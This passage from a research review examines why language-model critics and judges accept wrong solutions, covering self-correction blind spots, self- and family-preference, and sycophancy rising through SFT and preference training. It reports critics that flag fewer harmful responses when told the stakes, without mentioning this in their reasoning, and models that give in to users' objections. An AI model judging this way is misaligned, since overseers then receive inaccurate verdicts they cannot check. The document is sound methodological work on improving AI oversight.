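| 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own reply, so it can be large even when the drop in percentage points is small. A blind spot of 64.5% does not mean that models missed 64.5% of errors. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.1% to 2.0%, a drop of 16 points and a blind spot of 89%. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.7% to 42.7%, a drop of 57 points but a blind spot of only 57%. Experimenters should report both accuracies with the ratio.

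Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of training conversations, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In one collection of text by reasoning models, the typical example contained 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. On school mathematics, accuracy when the error was in the model's own reply rose from 2% to 36%, although more than 98% of the training examples were unrelated to mathematics. Accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, which also reduced the measured blind spot. Models with built-in reasoning had little or no blind spot.

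Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, which shows that the models could correct these errors. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, and "Wait" is a hint that something is wrong. It might also make a model abandon a correct answer, which would be a false rejection. Showing that "Wait" makes models better at telling right from wrong would require adding it to correct replies as well.

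### Why this is not an effect of authorship

Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, meaning whose turn the text is in. The experiment does not establish that the blind spot is leniency towards one's own work, because moving text from the user's message to the model's reply changes two things at once. The text becomes supposedly the model's own work, and the model has to continue an answer that may already look finished instead of starting a fresh reply in which it can solve the problem from the beginning.

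An experimenter can isolate the effect of the stated author by keeping the wrong solution in the user's message and changing only whether the message says "you wrote this earlier" or "another model wrote this". Most critics receive solutions in the user's message, so the blind spot mainly concerns models that check their work as they write it.

Tsui found a change in the models' internal activity that goes with the role. He measured it in two models as the average difference between the two placements, then subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" hardly affected this part of the model's activity, so it probably works differently.

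The benchmark's errors also came from outside the model being tested, and a model's own mistakes are much harder for it to correct. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The blind-spot formula is useless here because the model had already left these errors uncorrected. Its accuracy in its own reply is therefore zero by definition, and the blind spot is 100% however few errors it corrects when they are presented as a user's.

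We would expect a low rate if models make most of these mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge. A natural error, unlike a planted one, is the model's own mistake, and moving it to the user's message doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The 4.3% to 10.8% may overstate the benefit of the move, since a model that tries a problem again sometimes succeeds by chance. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to give the model the same questions again without the wrong answers.

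If a model's own turn makes it lenient, reviewing the work in a new conversation should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. A review in a new conversation found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for a single review in the original conversation. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new conversation, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records he could not verify and averaging the rest. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the review in a new conversation did better than a second review in the original one (28.6% against 21.7%).

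### Telling the critic what its verdict will lead to

An agreeable critic might also be more lenient toward the author when a bad verdict would have consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to judge whether responses were safe. They kept the responses the same and either gave the models no context, told them that low scores would lead to the author's retraining or permanent removal, or told them that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

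The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe when given no context and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the release of the model being judged. A critic weighing the consequences would be expected to become stricter, since a harmful model could be released to millions of users. The paper suggests that any mention of high stakes makes critics avoid conflict.

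The overall effect is small and uneven. The paper's summary reports average drops of 2.6 to 3.0 points in the share flagged as unsafe, but its full results show an average drop of 2.7 points on one of the two safety benchmarks and only 0.5 on the other. Across 72 combinations of critic, type of response, context and benchmark, the critics were more lenient in 46, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10. On the benchmark with the larger effect, they also flagged fewer safe responses, so much of the change looks like a shift in their threshold for flagging a response. The neutral prompt had no extra sentence, so any added remark about the evaluation might have had a similar effect. A fair control would add a sentence of the same length about something inconsequential, such as where the scores will be stored.

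Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 cases. They conclude that readers cannot detect the influence from the reasoning. The exact zero is suspicious because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should sometimes appear in reasoning about dangerous chemicals. The search may not have worked, and it needs to be tested on reasoning known to contain those words before anyone relies on the result.

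## Crossing generator and critic families

A critic may accept its own wrong solutions more often than those of other models, even when it isn't told who wrote them. Favouritism is only one possible reason. Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models check difficult proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so the reason was probably that Gemini's errors were harder to find, not that Gemini was lenient towards itself.

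An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by having every critic judge every generator's solutions without being told which model wrote them. The results form a grid with a row for each critic and a column for each generator. Self cells hold a model's verdicts on its own solutions, same-family cells hold its verdicts on solutions by other models in its family, and cross-family cells hold the rest.

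### Removing leniency and difficulty

Suppose three models from different families judge each other's wrong solutions and accept these shares of them:

| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C | Critic's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 73% | 51% | 41% | 55% |
| Critic B | 46% | 48% | 26% | 40% |
| Critic C | 31% | 21% | 23% | 25% |
| Generator's average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Critic A accepts its own errors 27 points more often than the other models' errors, while critic C seems slightly harder on itself. Both impressions are misleading, because A's errors are the hardest to catch and C's are the easiest. If the pairing made no difference, each cell would equal the critic's average plus the generator's average minus the overall average. So:

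pairing effect = cell − critic's average − generator's average + overall average.

For A judging itself, the expected rate is 55 + 50 − 40 = 65%, and the actual rate is 8 points higher. The actual rate is also 8 points higher than expected for B and C judging themselves (C's expected rate is 15%), and it is 4 points lower than expected in every other cell. All three models therefore accept their own errors 12 points more often than equally hard errors by another model.

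*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this correction can matter. Judges from four families chose between pairs of answers, and each judge's support for a family was the average share of comparisons it awarded to that family. The Qwen judge supported Qwen 16 points more than the other families, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues compared the four judges' support for the same family, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own by 7.6 points.

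Comparing judges on the same generator was enough there because a judge that must pick a winner can't be lenient to every answer. A critic that accepts or rejects solutions one at a time can be lenient to all of them, so the experimenter has to remove both the critic's average acceptance rate and the generator's. Logistic regression does this better than subtraction when some rates are near 0 or 100%, since a critic that already accepts 95% of solutions can't show a 12-point increase. The experimenter should run the same analysis on correct solutions to see whether the pairing changes the critic's threshold for acceptance or its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

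Even after the correction, a pairing effect can arise because the critic is unable to solve particular problems, without favouritism or a shared mistake. In a self cell, where a model judges its own solutions, every wrong solution comes from a problem that the model got wrong at least once, whereas many of the problems that other generators got wrong may be easy for it.

### A grid of 37 models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues built a much larger grid for *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the analysis covers the 21 that had further training after pretraining, which the paper sorts into four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

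The problems came from nine datasets. Six were existing benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), common sense (CSQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), and exam questions in science and in social science (both from MMLU). The other three were generated puzzles: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The prompt presented each solution as a student's answer, and the critic reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

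The paper's main measure is verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy if the generator keeps trying until the critic accepts a solution. If the generator is right with probability a, and the critic accepts a share T of correct solutions and a share F of wrong ones, then

gain = aT / [aT + (1 − a)F] − a.

If 60% of the generator's solutions are correct (a), and the critic accepts 90% of correct solutions (T) and 40% of incorrect ones (F), about 77% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 17 points. If F rises to 70%, the gain falls to 6 points. In a test on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, the formula predicted the improvement well.

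Gain is useful for choosing a critic but hard to compare across cells, because it also depends on the generator's accuracy. With the same T of 90% and F of 40%, a generator that is right 95% of the time gains less than 3 points, since it has few errors to remove. Small gains from self-checking in strong models are therefore partly due to their high accuracy, and the false acceptance rate is a better measure of leniency.

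Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems had higher false acceptance rates than weaker solvers when judging their own solutions or those of their family, but slightly lower rates when judging solutions from other families. They conclude that critics are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family.

The grid supports that conclusion less strongly than it could. When a model judges itself, a better critic is also a better generator, and better generators make errors that are harder to catch. The same is true to a lesser degree within a family, because a strong critic's family tends to include other strong models. Across families, critics of any strength judge a broadly similar set of generators, so the difficulty of the errors changes much less with critic strength. The rise in self and same-family cells could therefore come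 entirely from harder errors. The paper averages the cells of each kind without first subtracting each generator's average, although its data would allow this correction.

False acceptance rates showed no clear pattern with model size. Larger models were more accurate critics and rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false acceptance rates were often higher, including when DeepSeek models judged solutions from other models in their family.

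Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained most from critics in other families and hardly anything from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the errors left in their solutions have already passed one check by the same model, and a second would likely miss them too. This would also raise false acceptance when a model judges its own solutions, even if it has no bias toward its own work.

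All four DeepSeek models are Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, yet the paper counts DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 as unrelated families. This probably makes the difference between same-family and cross-family generator-critic pairs look smaller than it is.

### Why similar text is weak evidence

To find out whether critics favour solutions that resemble their own, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models in each family and measured how similar their solutions were. A separate model turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the similarity of two models was the average similarity of their embeddings on the same problems. This gave 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. In both groups, critics accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. Gain fell as similarity rose in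 the cross-family pairs but showed no strong trend in the same-family pairs.

The correlation does not show that similarity causes acceptance. An embedding of a whole solution reflects its argument and answer as well as its style, so two models that make the same mistake will tend to look similar. Generator strength could also explain some of the correlation. If the strongest generators write the most typical solutions, they will resemble most critics, and their errors will also be hard to catch. The 132 pairs also aren't independent, because they come from only 12 models. Half of the cross-family pairs join two of the three groups with Qwen roots, so a few closely related models could produce much of the trend.

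For a second measure, Lu and colleagues calculated how predictable each solution was to each critic, then subtracted the generator's average across critics. This largely removes differences between generators, and false acceptance still rose with predictability in both groups. However, a critic that finds all text predictable and also accepts nearly everything would create the same trend. Lu and colleagues say the results for gain also agree with the first analysis, but the same-family slope for gain is slightly positive, not negative.

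Awuni and colleagues tested both kinds of similarity, controlling for answer quality and length. Predictability helped predict which answer a judge chose, but embedding similarity, computed with the same model that Lu and colleagues used, did not. Accounting for predictability cut the estimated family preference by 61%. However, they measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, which often come before any conclusion, so it may reflect familiar writing more than a shared opinion. Their judges also mostly compared answers to open-ended requests, where there may be no mistake to share.

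### Splitting wrong solutions by the critic's own answer

A more direct test starts by asking the critic to solve each problem alone, without seeing the solution it will judge. The experimenter then compares how often it accepts wrong solutions whose answer it reached itself and wrong solutions whose answer it did not reach. Here are invented results for two critics that would look identical in the grid:

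| What drives acceptance | Generator | Critic alone reaches the same wrong answer | Accepted if it does | Accepted if it doesn't | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | Same family | 60% of solutions | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Shared mistakes | Other family | 20% of solutions | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Familiar reasoning | Same family | 60% of solutions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Familiar reasoning | Other family | 20% of solutions | 40% | 40% | 40% |

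Both critics accept 20 percentage points more of their own family's errors than of other families' errors. For the first critic, the generator's family has no further effect on acceptance once we account for whether the critic makes the same mistake itself. The second critic's acceptance rate depends on the generator's family, whether or not the critic makes the same mistake.

The solutions whose answer the critic did not reach should be split into two groups. In the first, the critic's own answer is right, so it has what it needs to reject the solution. In the second, the critic reaches a different wrong answer, so it cannot solve the problem either, but it does not share the generator's mistake. Comparing the second group with the solutions whose answer the critic did reach separates the effect of a shared mistake from the effect of being unable to solve the problem.

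The critic should solve each problem perhaps 20 times, because a single attempt can't show that it reaches a particular answer half the time. Free-response problems work better than multiple choice, because two models that both get a question wrong will often pick the same answer by chance when there are only three wrong options.

Even with this split, the experimenter only observes which mistakes the critic shares. In a stronger version, the experimenter chooses a wrong answer that the critic often reaches and another that it never reaches. A model from the critic's family and a model from another family then both write a solution leading to each answer. Comparing how often the critic accepts the four kinds of solution shows how much acceptance depends on the answer and how much on the writing.

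No published study seems to have run the full test on accept-or-reject verdicts, but several have run parts of it. In their main comparison, Roytburg and colleagues replaced a critic's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers could contain different mistakes, so the replacement could change the mistake as well as the author.

Jin and colleagues had six critics each judge wrong answers about medical images from all six generators, without showing which model wrote each answer. They collected 122,364 verdicts. Their regression controlled for each critic's leniency and how hard each generator's errors were to catch, and partly for some questions being hard for a particular critic. Even so, all six critics were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

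When these models solved questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they usually repeated their errors and corrected only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers. Shared mistakes are therefore a likely cause of the effect in the grid. But the paper does not report acceptance separately for repeated and unrepeated errors, which would have tested this explanation.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether critics simply favor their own answers. In a sample balanced between right and wrong answers, critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. Jin and colleagues take the 7.1-point difference as a sign that general self-preference can't be the whole explanation. But three of the six critics showed little or no difference in that direction, while Gemma alone showed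 a difference of 26 points. The 10.5-point gap may not reflect self-preference either. A critic that solves the problem again and compares answers will also accept more of its own correct answers, because it tends to reach them again.

### Familiar style without the critic's own mistake

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had models write wrong answers in their own style by planting the errors in the source passages. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, and each model then checked every answer against the originals. Critics flagged the false claims in their own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than other critics flagged them in those answers (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7), so they showed no clear leniency towards themselves.

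The results for each critic again show why both the critic and generator averages must be removed. Gemini flagged false claims in its own answers 6.0 percentage points more often than the other two critics did, but it was the strictest critic of every generator's answers. GPT and Grok flagged false claims in their own answers 3.8 and 3.7 points less often than the other critics did. Removing each critic's and each generator's average from the published rates leaves differences of −0.5 points for GPT, −0.4 for Grok and −0.1 for Gemini.

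A familiar style therefore seems to have little effect when the critic has decisive evidence, although it could still matter when the critic has only its own knowledge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) removed style as a cue in a different way, by having the critic rewrite a competitor's answer in its own words before choosing between the rewritten answer and the critic's original one. If style were the main reason critics choose their own wrong answers, the rewriting should have made this less common. It became more common, and the paper suggests that the critic was now choosing mainly by whether it agreed with the content.

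Judges do not always favour answers from their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for this preference in ratings of answers written by three models, after adjusting for question difficulty, quality differences seen by human raters and the view shared by other judges. No family's judges favoured its answers by more than 0.03 standard deviations, and none of the effects was distinguishable from chance.

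### How often models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes can explain a family effect only if they are more common within families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

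In a second collection, with 71 models, when two models were both marked wrong on a question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected at random. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since more accurate models agreed more on their errors even across companies. Faulty answer keys could account for part of that. As models become more accurate, a larger share of their supposed errors will be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and accurate models will tend to agree on those.

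These figures suggest that a critic from another company still shares many of the generator's mistakes. Company names are also an imperfect guide to which models are related. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a critic that accepts answers that match its own. This critic overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. The simulation assumes that critics work this way, so it isn't evidence that real critics do, but it shows that a critic can produce a family effect without having any preference.

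Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used real verdicts. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, but a simpler version uses only the answers they choose. Two models that are each right on 60% of questions with four options would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3, or 41%, of them by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is 0.40.

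Nine critics then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. Every critic accepted more answers from models similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

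The result fits the shared-mistakes explanation better than the embedding analysis does, because similarity was calculated from the models' chosen options, without any of their prose. But the similarity measure also rises when two models find the same questions easy. Goel and colleagues' acceptance rates also combine correct and wrong answers, so a critic could accept more answers from a similar model partly because it recognises more of that model's correct ones.

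### Leniency across families

Critics can also be very lenient towards models they have no connection with. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, asked multimodal models to judge whether software agents had completed tasks on websites and computers. The agents were built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS-1.5, and they succeeded in 47% and 22% of tasks. The critics came from several families:

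| Critic | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 4% | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 8% | 1.25 | −0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 7% | 1.50 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 1.64 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 1.85 | −0.15 |

Every critic leaned towards accepting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had powered one of the agents, was in the middle of the range. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias and say that using a critic from a different family is not enough to remove it. A preference for familiar prose can't explain it, because the critics were shown screenshots and actions but not the text that the agents had written. An accurate expectation of how often the agents succeed can't explain it either, because most attempts failed, although the critics weren't told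 that.

Asking the critic to describe how such a task is normally done before it saw what the agent had done helped more than changing its model family might. Gemini's false acceptance rate fell from 45% to 24%, while its false rejection rate rose from 6% to 12%. The criterion c moved from −0.71 to −0.23, but sensitivity d′ rose only from 1.68 to 1.88, so most of the improvement came from a stricter threshold.

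The study can't rule out a family effect on top of this leniency, because it used one agent for each set of tasks and so didn't cross agent families with critic families. It does show that a family effect can't account for most false acceptance in this setting, since critics from different model families than the agents accepted between a fifth and three fifths of the failures.

A critic from another family may still catch errors that one from the generator's own family would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had other models search for the planted errors from his earlier study, all in work by Claude Opus 4.6. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, 52% were found by both when the same model did both reviews, and 37–46% when different models did. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews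 by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

A grid can also miss a mistake that every family makes. All the critics accept it, and the correction treats it as a hard-to-detect error by the generator. The pairing effect is then zero, even though the shared mistake caused all of those acceptances. Splitting solutions by the critic's own answer would still detect this, because that comparison doesn't depend on whether the critic and generator are related.

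## Comparing critics before and after preference training

If preference training makes a critic agreeable, the model should lean further towards accepting after that training. Experimenters can test this on models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Each checkpoint judges the same correct and wrong solutions, all written by an unrelated model, and the experimenter compares the checkpoints' sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c).

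The SFT and DPO checkpoints are the most useful pair to compare because they differ only in preference training. Comparing the base checkpoint with the released model measures the combined effect of every post-training stage, and those stages can differ widely between developers.

The false acceptance rate alone could miss the effect, because training also changes a model's skill. Suppose two checkpoints score as follows:

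| Checkpoint | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 31% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| After DPO | 31% | 14% | 1.6 | −0.3 |

Preference training made the critic much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but also more lenient, so its false acceptance rate did not change. Without a bias toward accepting or rejecting, the DPO checkpoint would have accepted only 21% of the wrong solutions.

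### Getting usable verdicts from every checkpoint

A base checkpoint asked to judge a solution may instead continue the text with another problem, or never reach a verdict. Lu and colleagues, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, discarded outputs that lacked a final answer in the requested format. Discarding such outputs could bias a comparison of training stages, because a base model might reach a verdict mainly on the easier solutions and so be scored on an easier set than later checkpoints.

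*From Leniency to Suspicion* handled this better. It compared base and post-trained models as fact-checkers to see whether training made them doubt people in lower-status jobs, and most of its controls would work for critics too. Each prompt contained four worked examples, two true and two false, and stopped just before the answer. The experimenters then read the probabilities that the model gave to the next word and calculated

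p = P(False) / [P(True) + P(False)].

The base model only has to continue a pattern, and every checkpoint gets the same prompt.

A graded measure also detects shifts too small to change a verdict. In a separate test of commercial models, the experimenters mentioned that the person who posted a claim had two earlier posts rated false. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then rated the claim more likely to be false, but their one-word verdicts barely changed.

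Reading a probability straight after the question gives the critic no chance to reason, so a critic that normally reasons before judging may look worse than it is. Experimenters should therefore score immediate verdicts at every checkpoint, and also score reasoned verdicts at the checkpoints that can produce them.

The fact-checking study accepted a model's results only if the model passed three checks at every stage:

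- The answer words together received at least half of the probability.
- The model separated true claims from false ones by at least 0.5 on the z scale, the scale that d′ also uses.
- The model responded to a positive control, meaning a change that ought to matter. Here, the two earlier false posts had to make it more doubtful.

Five of the 11 models tested failed at least one check. OLMo-2 1B and Tülu-3 8B could hardly tell true from false, and OLMo-2 13B failed the positive control. After training, Olmo-3.1 32B put at most 3% of its probability on the answer words. Such failures still produced numbers that looked like real effects.

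The positive control should use the same channel as the factor under study. If the experiment tests whether a user's hopes sway the critic, the control could be a user message reporting that a proof checker found an error. If the critic ignores even this message, the experiment can't show that hopes have no effect.

### Drift, rescaling and recipes

Training shifts a model's reactions to all kinds of details, including meaningless ones. *From Leniency to Suspicion* measured this drift with each poster's favourite colour, star sign, favourite season and pet. For each detail, the experimenters divided the possible values into two arbitrary groups and calculated how much training changed the difference between them. Twelve such comparisons gave the estimate

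σ²_drift = max(0, average Δ² − average SE²),

where Δ is the change in each comparison and SE its standard error. An effect Δ of the poster's job counted only if

Δ − 1.96 √(SE² + σ²_drift) > 0.

This correction can change a conclusion about a critic. Suppose a critic is more lenient when a request says "here is my solution" instead of "here is a solution", and this effect grows by 0.10 during preference training, with a standard error of 0.03. The ordinary 95% interval for the growth is 0.04 to 0.16. If the effects of meaningless wording changes drift during training with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval widens to −0.01 to 0.21, and the growth could just be drift. Such drift is realistic, since training in the fact-checking study moved reactions to a favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as the job effect.

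A change in the critic's overall threshold needs a different control from a difference between two wordings. One option is to ask every checkpoint yes-or-no questions where nobody would hope for a particular answer, such as whether a number is prime. If the critic's bias towards "yes" also grows on these questions, the cause is probably not agreeableness about solutions.

The study describes three pitfalls from its own earlier mistakes: drift, undetected failures of the kind just described, and rescaling. Rescaling a model's original bias to account for its growth in skill can create a misleading effect. In one model with 7 billion parameters, skill at telling true from false grew about 2.5-fold during training. To test whether bias had grown more than skill, the experimenters multiplied the original bias by 2.5 before subtracting it from the final one, and found an apparent job effect of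 +0.069. The raw change was only +0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. These figures imply a bias of about −0.04 before training and −0.03 after it, so the multiplication created nearly the whole effect.

Thresholds present the same problem. If a critic's d′ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while c stays at −0.3, its leniency as measured by c hasn't changed. Dividing c by d′ moves the threshold from −0.6 to −0.2, which suggests the critic has become less lenient. But the share of wrong solutions a critic would have to expect to justify this threshold falls from 46% to 39%, which suggests it has become more lenient. All three calculations are valid, so an experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the data can report whichever result they prefer. It is better to name raw c as the main measure in advance, publish both acceptance rates, and use the other measures as checks.

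*From Leniency to Suspicion* compared two post-training recipes that start from the same base checkpoint, Llama-3.1 70B, to test whether an effect comes from post-training in general. Meta's own recipe changed the job bias by −0.002, and the Tülu-3 recipe changed it by +0.021, or a little under one percentage point. The bias changed by +0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, which has a different base but shares training data with Tülu-3. The recipe therefore mattered more than the base. In Tülu-3 70B, the bias had grown by 0.012 after SFT and by a total of 0.016 after DPO, so more than half of the final change came before any preference training.

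A base checkpoint may already have been trained on instruction data. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed OLMo-3 7B through pretraining and found that its tendency to yield to users rose sharply when its developers began mixing instruction examples into the text. An experimenter who assumes that base checkpoint has seen no instruction data would miss this earlier increase.

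### Qwen and Nemotron critics

Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of critics before and after post-training, using the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Post-training raised the models' problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, post-trained models checking their own solutions accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer correct ones than base models checking theirs. Post-training also made the models substantially more useful for checking other families' solutions.

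General agreeableness does not explain this pattern well, because it should raise false acceptance whoever wrote the solution. As in the grid of 37 models, the rise in false acceptance when the model checks its own solutions could come from the solutions rather than the critic, because the trained model's errors are probably harder to find than the base model's.

The result provides little evidence about preference training in any case. Lu and colleagues attribute it mainly to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method used to improve reasoning in both model families. Without intermediate checkpoints, the study can't show what each stage of training contributed.

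The name of a training stage can hide much of a checkpoint's earlier training, as with three checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used to write and check olympiad proofs in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. The SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints both start from the third, the general release, which had already been through post-training. Neither is a later stage of the other, and the set includes no version of either from before preference training.

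The two specialists also trained on different tasks. About 57% of the SFT checkpoint's 414,890 examples show a model checking a proof. Moshkov and colleagues kept every example in which the proof received full or half marks, but only some of those in which it received zero, so that wrong proofs would not dominate. This could teach the checkpoint to expect a larger share of good proofs than the original mix would have. The reinforcement learning checkpoint trained only on writing proofs. Comparing each with the general release would show how training in checking and training in proving affect a critic, but it wouldn't test agreeableness.

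Together, the specialists still gave too much credit to some wrong proofs. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, their scores implied a total of about 32 points, while the official graders awarded 30. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the submitted proofs earned one point each. A separate panel of models made the same overestimate, so the error wasn't unique to these checkpoints.

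### Where yielding to users arises

Many more studies have measured how training changes sycophancy than how it changes false acceptance, and the sycophancy results appear at first to conflict. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them answered correctly, then objected to the answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO.

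Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, concluded that preference training plays a secondary role. They ran three benchmarks on every training stage of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under rebuttal, and the other two measure agreement with opinions and flattery in personal advice. In all nine pairings of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the score reached after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

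On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but this ratio understates the effect of preference training because a model that ignored the user would still agree half the time. DPO accounted for 36% of the rise from the base model's score.

On giving up an answer under objection, the studies agree about the direction of change once the recipes are kept apart. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, provide a third set of results:

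| Study | Tülu 3 8B, from SFT to DPO | OLMo, from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Slight fall | 12% → 32% (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Yang and colleagues, SycEval | 50.9% → 45.1% | 60.5% → 63.8% (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Yao and colleagues | Fall | Rise (OLMo 2 7B) |

The effect sizes still differ greatly for OLMo 3. Most of Blank's objections contained no argument, while SycEval's rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to justifications and citations. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to SycEval's rebuttals 60% of the time, so preference training had less room to raise the rate. SycEval also scores each checkpoint on its own correct answers, which may come from different questions at each stage, so Blank's fixed set of questions is the better control.

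Blank and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to showing a cause. Half of OLMo 3's main preference data paired an answer by Qwen3-32B, marked as preferred, with one by Qwen3-0.6B, marked as rejected. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. A model trained with the labels reversed gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 12% for the SFT checkpoint. Both training runs used the same prompts, answers and method, so the direction of the preferences must have caused the difference.

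The preferred answers did not openly agree with users more often than the rejected ones. A language model judged that 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones endorsed a view in the prompt. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it. The sycophancy seems to come from many tiny differences between the two Qwen models, so preference training can make a model give in to users even if raters don't like being agreed with.

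Yang and colleagues searched the training data for an internal pattern associated with sycophancy and found it about as strong, on average, in SFT data as in preference data. This similarity doesn't rule out preference data as a cause, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and the pattern was stronger in the preferred answers in all three model families. They also point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already been through preference training, so an effect that appears at SFT may still have started with the preferences used to train them.

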